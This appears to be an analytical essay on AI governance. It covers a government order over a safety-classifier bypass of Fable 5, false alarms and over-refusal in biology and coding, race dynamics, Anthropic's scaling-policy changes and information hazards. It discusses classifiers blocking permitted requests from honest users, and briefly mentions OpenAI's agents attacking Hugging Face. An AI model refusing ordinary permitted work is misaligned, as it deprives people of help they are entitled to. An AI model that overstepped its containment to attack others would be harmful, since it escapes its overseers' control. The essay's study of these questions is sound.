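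Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and chose which models to compare, but outside experts largely supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end.

On the public evidence, the order was probably a false alarm about the bypass. Officials also had a wider concern. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level should go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. This is a better argument for delay because it doesn't depend on a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. But according to a source close to Anthropic, the government knew about the release beforehand and did not object.

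#### The cost and the reversal

The public lost access to Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, for more than 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warned that companies with the model built into their software might face interruptions and might need to check which employees were foreign nationals. The order also cut off Mythos 5 for the partners using it to find and fix security flaws. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26.

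The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Lutnick did not address in that statement whether the original evidence had justified the order.

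The new classifier made the model slightly safer, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The cooperation may prove more useful than the classifier, but officials could have asked for that cooperation without taking the model away from everyone.

With an if-then rule, Anthropic would have known beforehand what kind of bypass would bring an order and what would end the order. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed scoring bypasses on four questions: how much a bypass lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first question.

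However, if each model is compared only with what is already available, a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any single release failing the test. With a fixed threshold, a model would fail once the total increase became too large.

### What false alarms cost

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it could not yet reliably tell which ones were dangerous. The system sent blocked requests to a weaker model, so people asking about symptoms or blood tests got less help than Fable 5 could have given. Anthropic thought this was better than withholding Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. In August, an update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug research.

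Even an accurate classifier will refuse many honest users when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone trying to make a weapon, and the classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests and only 1% of harmless ones. It will then block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. That may be acceptable if the dangerous request could lead to an epidemic and each honest user loses only a few minutes, but it's harder to justify when an honest user is developing a vaccine.

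Developers can reduce these refusals by improving the classifier or by deciding that fewer kinds of requests are dangerous. Anthropic seems to have done some of both in cybersecurity. When it released Fable 5.1, it reported 60% fewer false positives in that field, partly because it now let the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them.

False alarms can also make people less willing to believe the next warning. A survey about the laboratory trial gives a rare measurement of this effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the real figure. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again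 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small shift seems sensible after one disappointing test of models that were already out of date, but the public may lose trust in warnings more quickly.

A more serious problem is that companies may not admit that a model has reached a threshold. A developer that reports a danger has to pay for safeguards and may lose customers, while one that tests less thoroughly can truthfully say it found nothing. The June order gave companies another reason to keep quiet. Anthropic had warned loudly about Mythos's hacking skills, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), thought the company had brought the order on itself: "eventually a government takes you at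 your word." Other companies could conclude that it is safer to describe their models less frankly. Outside testing would help because a company could no longer avoid a bad result by not looking for it. Governments could also respond more mildly to dangers that companies honestly report than to those they hide.

### How much evidence to wait for

The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm.

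Some writers want governments to wait. The newsletter AI Snake Oil, written by computer scientists, argued in 2024 that nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) replied that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact odds. Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the chance of extinction by breaking it into parts, such as the chance that a very capable AI has goals that conflict with people's, and looking for precedents for each.

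Tokson is right that uncertainty is no reason to ignore a danger. But the estimates are less reliable than Tokson suggests, since they come from multiplying several guesses. Tokson also recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Under Gardiner's conditions, that makes sense only if people care little about the benefits they give up, and many people care a lot about the benefits of AI.

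Some supporters of evidence-based AI policy don't want to wait for more evidence before acting. In 2025, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers called for policies that would produce better evidence, such as incentives to test models before release and legal protection for outside researchers who examine them. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agreed that governments should seek evidence, but warned that demanding too much of it before acting favours inaction. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such demands to delay regulation.

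The critics' warning applies especially well to AI, because developers hold most of the evidence. If a company may release a model freely until someone else proves it dangerous, it has little reason to pay for a test that might prove it. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The companies launched four new leading models while it was running, so a government that waited for a trial of each model would always act too late.

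METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. In the meantime, governments could require less evidence for measures that impose little burden. Little more than a plausible concern is needed to justify requiring tests of a model, but an order to withdraw a model that hundreds of millions of people use should require evidence that the model gives attackers something they didn't already have.

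Governments could also decide in advance how they would respond to a particular result. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A government that thinks such an increase would justify stricter rules could announce them now, before any company knows whether its own model will trigger them.

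## How competition changes the case for restraint

A developer that holds back a dangerous model prevents harm only if nobody else causes it. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model at the same time, the developer may give up a month of benefits and prevent very little harm.

The waiting rule can take this into account with one more quantity, r, the chance that another party would cause the same harm anyway. Waiting then pays when

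p × q × (1 − r) × L > B × T.

In the earlier example, a month's delay lost 10 units of benefit but gave an even chance of averting a disaster of 1,000 units, so waiting was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 2%. If r is 80%, waiting prevents only a fifth as much harm, so the chance of danger must be above 10%. Once r reaches 98%, waiting isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain.

It is easy to overestimate r by confusing the chance that someone else will build a similar system with the chance that someone else's system will do the harm. Suppose five companies each have a model with an independent 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If one company drops out and the other four go ahead, the chance that at least one of their models causes the disaster is 34%. So r is 34%, even though the rivals are certain to go ahead. r would be much higher if the models shared a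 hidden flaw, since they would then probably all be dangerous or all be safe.

The value of r also depends on the kind of harm. It is often high for misuse, because criminals refused by one chatbot can try another. It is low for accidents inside a laboratory. For example, OpenAI could have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face by containing them properly, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did.

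A pause can make things worse if it lets a more careless rival take the lead. With p at 20% and r at 80%, the one-month delay prevents 20 units of harm on average and gives up 10 units of benefit, a net gain of 10. That gain disappears if the delay also makes a reckless rival one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster.

### Two games

Rivals face the same choice, so r depends partly on what they expect each other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, has two simple models of this. In both, two developers each choose to be careful or to rush, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for the developer choosing.

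| | The other is careful | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Rush, in a prisoner's dilemma** | 4 | 1 |
| **Rush, in an assurance game** | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get a payoff of 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Trust does not help, because a developer who is sure the other will be careful still gains by rushing.

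In an assurance game, rushing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a careless winner is likely to suffer from its own model. If c is the chance that the other developer will be careful, being careful is worth 3c on average and rushing is worth 1 + c, so being careful is better when c is above 50%. Two developers who trust each other will both be careful, while two who don't will both rush, even though both would do better if both were careful.

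Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma because a company that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk also exists in an assurance game, but there a company would slow down if it were sure its rivals would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same thing, since it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down.

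Companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, a month before the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slowdown. In neither game would a developer be careful while expecting the other to rush, so a short delay taken alone must be less of a disadvantage than the table implies. In September, Alberto still counted OpenAI as one of two companies dominating the frontier in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, though a six-month pause might have turned out differently.

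Governments have sounded more like players in a prisoner's dilemma. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". If winning is worth that much, rushing alone is far better than being careful together. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposed slowdown an attempt to curb China's AI development. That may show distrust more than a wish to win, but in an assurance game distrust is enough to make both sides rush.

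The two governments may have different preferences. A government with assurance-game preferences would hold back if it expected the other to, but it would rush if it knew the other would rush regardless.

Outsiders can change these payoffs. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, which succeed by being on time and not crashing (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Airlines compete hard, but an airline that gained a few minutes by skipping inspections would lose its customers after a crash. If customers and regulators punished AI failures as severely, the payoff for being the only company to rush might fall from 4 to 2.

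### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. It shows how the danger depends on the number of competitors, their hostility and their knowledge of one another.

- Each team has an AI-building capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
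- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others. The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high µ means capability matters much more than risk-taking. When µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

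In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount, x. Its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would sometimes have won anyway, with a chance of 1/n if there are n teams, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by x. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

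s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks. With more enmity, it has more to gain by winning.

The other two versions have more complicated formulas. The table gives the chance of disaster under all three, with µ set to 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
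|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the danger. A team that discovers it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Knowing nobody's capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own or knowing everyone's. Which of the latter two is safer depends on the model's parameters. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, knowing everyone's capability is safer, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful.

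Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If skill matters much more (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

In the model, dropping out of the race can also make disaster less likely, which counts against the claim that stopping is pointless. If one of two teams drops out, the other has nobody to beat and no reason to skimp on safety. With µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, staying in the race is worth 0.33 to a team on average. Dropping out is worth 0.5, because the rival's AI is then certain to succeed. With five teams, one team's exit makes much less difference, because the other four still race. The chance of disaster falls only from 72% to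 68%.

The way the danger changes with rivalry is more believable than any of these percentages. Real companies release many models instead of running one race, and they can make agreements, so the percentages should not be taken as estimates for them.

The model's results about knowledge don't necessarily count against inspections, because its teams learn about each other's capability and cannot make binding promises about safety. An inspector could confirm that a rival is taking its promised precautions without revealing how close it is to winning. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that friendlier teams might agree to be safer than the race would otherwise allow, and suggested joint projects as one way to reduce enmity.

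### Anthropic's promise to pause

Fear of falling behind helped persuade Anthropic to abandon the industry's best-known promise of restraint. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic's promise always included an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how that exception widened. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds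 without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would also urge the US government to act in that case. Many people still understood the promise as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. This implies that r is high and that pausing may raise it further. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

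In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly passing them, and these uncertain findings had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company alone might also be unable to provide some of the protections required at higher levels. The post cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that stopping the most capable national spy agencies from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

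That last reason is strong, because a company that promises to pause until it has a protection nobody can build has promised to stop indefinitely. But it is a reason to change only that requirement. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause until it had the protections it was able to build.

Some commitments remained unconditional. Anthropic still promises at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. A separate list of safety goals is public but not binding. Stronger measures, such as security against most national governments, became recommendations for the whole industry.

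Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. They also thought the old policy had discouraged the company from admitting that a model had reached a threshold. They liked the new reports but noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

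Their main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry, and keeping it would have shown how seriously Anthropic took the danger. A report that risks are too high will have less effect if the company carries on regardless. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and thought a company so worried about collective action should campaign harder for regulation.

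Anthropic still exercises some restraint. It withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills, even though its new policy no longer mentioned cyber operations. The latest version available, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even when the policy does not require it. Because this leaves the decision with Anthropic, competitors cannot plan around it as they could around a firm promise.

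### Promises that depend on rivals

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now has three that depend on its competitors.

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead,** it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If every relevant competitor has strong safety measures,** Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it can.
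- **If one competitor introduces a much better protection,** and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay a model.

The two promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if using AI to do AI research seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic could therefore build a model that is dangerous in some other way without triggering either promise.

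The conditions are also hard to meet. If two companies are level, the first promise binds neither, since neither is clearly ahead. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier meets the standard, so one careless company would release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be only about a third.

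The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to weaken its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

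This last condition makes OpenAI's clause safer than a simple promise to match, which two companies could keep even if both were reckless. If each has to be a little more careful than the other, neither can justify low standards by pointing to the other's. But the condition only works if someone can compare the two companies' safeguards, which is difficult when much of the evidence is secret.

Setting an example can sometimes lower r without a formal agreement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, and 11 companies had done so by early 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice.

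In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's example influences other companies but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic races to build more powerful AI to gain that influence, which makes the others race too. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. This seems right about safety practices, since a slightly less advanced company can still publish a good risk report or attract idealistic staff. None of these examples shows that rivals would copy a pause, which is a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a policy document.

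### Proposals for a joint slowdown

In June 2026, companies began to call openly for a coordinated way to slow down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* proposed creating the option of a pause that developers in several countries could verify. Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could, among other things, help the world slow frontier development when necessary. They described the incentives of commercial and national competition as "hard to escape".

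In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and its signatories disagreed about whether slowing down would be wise. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

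Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In the first of the plan's three stages, independent evaluators would get the same access as AI companies' employees. Anthropic promised to allow this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

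*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the Anthropic CEO's call to slow down. Altman also promised to let evaluators in. But agreeing to slow down is easy while nobody has defined "slow". Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse but not the danger of a model escaping from a laboratory.

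#### The lead over China

Amodei's essay argues that democracies should not slow down by themselves for longer than American companies' lead over companies in authoritarian countries. In the rule, r stays fairly low during a pause shorter than the lead, because Chinese developers cannot yet build an equally capable model. Once they catch up, r rises sharply. If the lead were six months, a three-month pause would be easy to defend on these grounds, but a two-year pause would not.

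No American company can use the country's lead over China to slow down on its own. If Anthropic paused for three months, OpenAI might overtake it long before any Chinese developer did. An agreement among American companies would therefore be valuable even if China never joined, because it would let them use that lead to slow down together.

Observers disagree about how far China trails the West in AI. Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance, while Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up.

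A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise interpreted Anthropic's June proposal as workable only if both the United States and China took part. But Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China had similar doubts about the speed of development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treated the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and expressed doubt that the race could slow.

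#### Law and self-interest

Competition law may also be an obstacle for American companies, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might forbid a joint pause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing safety with each other by September. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver to let companies coordinate on safety, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought they could work together without one. Both could be right, because sharing test results restricts competition much less than agreeing not to train a model.

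Critics suspect that a slowdown would suit the companies proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf therefore objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was probably an attempt to get regulations written in their favour.

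Sacks's test is unfair to a company in an assurance game, which would sincerely prefer a joint slowdown but refuse to slow down alone. The test is reasonable for smaller steps, such as admitting evaluators, which a sincere company can take without waiting for others. Karpf's concern is harder to answer, because a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader even if the leader is sincere.

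The Internet Governance Project, a research group, raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026). It disputes that AI improving itself would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Someone who accepts this objection would lower p for that danger and might see no need for a slowdown, however easy it was to coordinate.

### What verification changes

Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game. Suppose two developers each promise to be careful for as long as the other is. If one secretly rushes, inspectors catch it with probability d, and always early enough for the other to start rushing too. A developer that cheats gets a payoff of 1 if caught and 4 if not, or 4 − 3d on average. Keeping the promise yields 3 if the other developer does the same, so cheating is the worse choice when d is above one in three.

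A developer still has to consider that the other developer may never have meant to keep its promise, but good inspections reduce how much trust an agreement needs. If inspectors catch 60% of cheats, making a conditional promise and keeping it is the better choice when the chance that the other developer will do the same is above one-third. If they catch 90%, that chance only has to be above about 6%.

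An agreement to pause assumes that inspectors would catch cheating early enough, which is difficult. If a few months of secret training would give a company a lead nobody could overcome, finding out afterwards would be useless. Anthropic's June essay explains that companies can conceal training more easily than governments can conceal missile silos, that the same chips and data have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but notes that such systems took decades to build. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

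Placing evaluators inside American companies is a much easier first step. They could check whether a promised training pause was real, at least at the companies that admitted them. If even a few companies took part in a verified pause, each would learn something about r that it now has to guess.

### "If we stop, others will not"

This argument can be correct for every company that uses it and still lead all of them into a disaster. In the earlier example, five companies each have a model with a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, with a loss of 1,000 units. Suppose that shelving a model would prevent any harm from it but give up 70 units of benefit. If the other four companies go ahead, shelving the fifth model lowers the overall chance of disaster from 41% to 34%, which prevents 66 units of harm on average. That is less than the 70 units of benefit given up, so the fifth company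 should go ahead even if it cares about everyone equally.

All five companies can reason this way, and together they run a 41% chance of disaster. Shelving all their models would have given up 350 units of benefit and prevented 410 units of harm, so the group made a mistake even though each company was right about what it could achieve alone.

If one company stops anyway, the calculation changes for the rest. Each of the remaining four now has only three rivals going ahead, and shelving its model prevents 73 units of harm. That is more than 70, so it should stop too. The first company to stop accepts a small loss but may persuade the others to follow. (This depends on the numbers being so close. If shelving a model gave up 85 units, at least three companies would have to stop before it was worthwhile for another.)

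Companies that care less about harm to other people would not follow. If each counts only half of the harm as its own loss, shelving its model saves it at most 50 units, even if all the others have stopped, so it will not give up 70 units to do so. Yet each would lose only 70 units if all five shelved their models, compared with about 205 if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and one company's restraint would not persuade the others to stop. That would take fines, legal liability or a law that applied to them all.

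The argument is strongest when a rival is close behind, is no more careful and would do the same harm regardless. It is weak when a company has a clear lead, or when the danger is an accident in its own laboratory. It is also a poor reason to skip precautions that sacrifice little. With r at 80%, the month's delay that gave up 10 units was worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 10%, but a precaution that gives up 1 unit and works equally well is worthwhile above 1%.

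A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to choose a high estimate of r. When such reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. That is better than leaving the estimate to executives, but an evaluator with inside access to several companies could also check whether the rivals were as close, or as careless, as Anthropic believed.

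## What makes withholding information effective

A developer controls when it releases its own model, but it can't stop other people from finding the same software flaw that the model found. Whether keeping a dangerous discovery secret works therefore depends on how slowly others make it and whether defenders use that time well.

### Kinds of dangerous information

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogued the ways knowledge can do harm, but did not try to assess how common these harms are or whether the benefits of openness outweigh them.

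Suppose an AI laboratory's model finds a way to break into software that many hospitals use for patients' records. The laboratory could keep all or part of this secret.

| What it could withhold | In the hospital example | Who would gain most from it |
|---|---|---|
| **The fact that it is possible** | A model has found a way in | Skilled teams that had not thought it worth trying |
| **The finding** | Which part of the software is faulty, and why | Attackers who can write their own attack program |
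| **The method** | How the laboratory got its model to find the flaw | Teams that want to find other flaws |
| **The data** | The examples used to train the model | Teams that could repeat the work but not collect the examples |
| **The finished tool** | A working attack program, or the model itself | People with little skill or money |

Announcing only that something is possible often gives away much of the information being withheld. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. Proof that someone has succeeded also gives others a reason to try. If a search costs $1 million and success is worth $5 million, a team that sees a 10% chance of success expects to get back only $500,000, so it won't try. If news of someone else's success raises that chance to 60%, the expected return is $3 million. The news may also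 narrow the search, since anyone who hears about the hospital flaw knows which program to examine.

Even public information can become more dangerous when people draw attention to it. An attacker has many options, and a prominent debate about one of them signals that it is promising. Clumsy censorship can also draw attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A laboratory may therefore want to conceal that it is withholding information, but then outsiders cannot check whether it had a good reason.

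### Conditions for a useful secret

The hospital laboratory needs the flaw to stay secret until its software is repaired. The repair may need many people, but each person who knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that an outsider finds the flaw, and a 1% chance for each person who knows about it that they let it out through carelessness, theft or choice. If five people know and the repair takes six months, the secret has a 66% chance of lasting long enough. If 20 people know, the chance falls to 27%. Telling the extra 15 people is worthwhile only if they can cut the repair to just under two months or less.

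A leak does less damage if attackers also need skill, money or materials. In biology these obstacles can be large. Novices have struggled to complete basic virology tasks, for example. In software the obstacles have been smaller. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, Ablon and Bogart found that professionals typically took 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, although one attack took 955 days. AI is now shortening this delay. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes language models developing attacks from a published fix.

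A software fix gives attackers information because they can compare the new version of the program with the old one and see what changed. This exposes users who are slow to install the fix. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of AI research on software flaws, a fix for programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

Extra time also does little to help defenders who are too busy to use it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) wrote that the projects he helps coordinate already allow up to 90 days of secrecy, but that their processes were "bursting at the seams" with reports.

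If nobody can repair the fault, secrecy only postpones the harm. Postponing it may still be worthwhile, but the secret has to be kept for as long as the danger lasts.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They begin with what each side would have known anyway. Attackers gain little from publication if they would soon have made the discovery themselves, or if they cannot understand or apply it. The people who gain most can use the discovery but could not have made it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. This range depends on what someone publishes. A scientific insight helps near-experts most, while a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one.

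Publication helps defenders only if they did not already know about the problem and can do something about it. Someone has to work on a solution, a good solution has to exist, and people have to adopt it.

By these standards, it is usually sensible to publish a software flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and there was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear technology is an even clearer case for secrecy, because a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

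Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend against than ordinary software flaws, because AI systems can imitate people and so exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers could train their systems to evade the detector. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are among the most likely to make a discovery themselves even if nobody publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

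Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between AI and software needs updating, because some of the most dangerous AI capabilities of 2026 are for attacking software. People can patch a flaw that a model finds, so the usual practice of disclosing it still makes sense. Publishing the model, or the method that made it so good, is more like disclosing thousands of flaws at once to maintainers who are already overloaded. That is a strong reason for caution about the method, though not the one Shevlane and Dafoe emphasised.

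They also rejected the excuse that someone else will publish soon, arguing that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good way to choose a shared rule, but if a researcher's rivals will publish next month regardless, withholding can protect people for only a month.

### The case for openness

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about how it works except the key. An army can change a key much faster than it can replace a cipher system. Computer scientists call this Kerckhoffs's principle and often cite it against "security through obscurity", meaning protection that works only while nobody understands the system. Fewer people examine a secret design, so its owner may not learn of a weakness until after others have found it.

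The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, explained when this reasoning applies. Publishing software code can help defenders, because flaws are hard to hide anyway and outside programmers can help fix them, but an army gains little by publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders can't teach it much about them.

Supporters of open science add that other researchers need access to dangerous work to check it and build defences. A team at the University of Washington made this argument about Grover, a model it designed to write fake news. The team reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own model, and that studying Grover would help others detect fake news written this way. When OpenAI held back the largest versions of its GPT-2 model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding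 it was futile.

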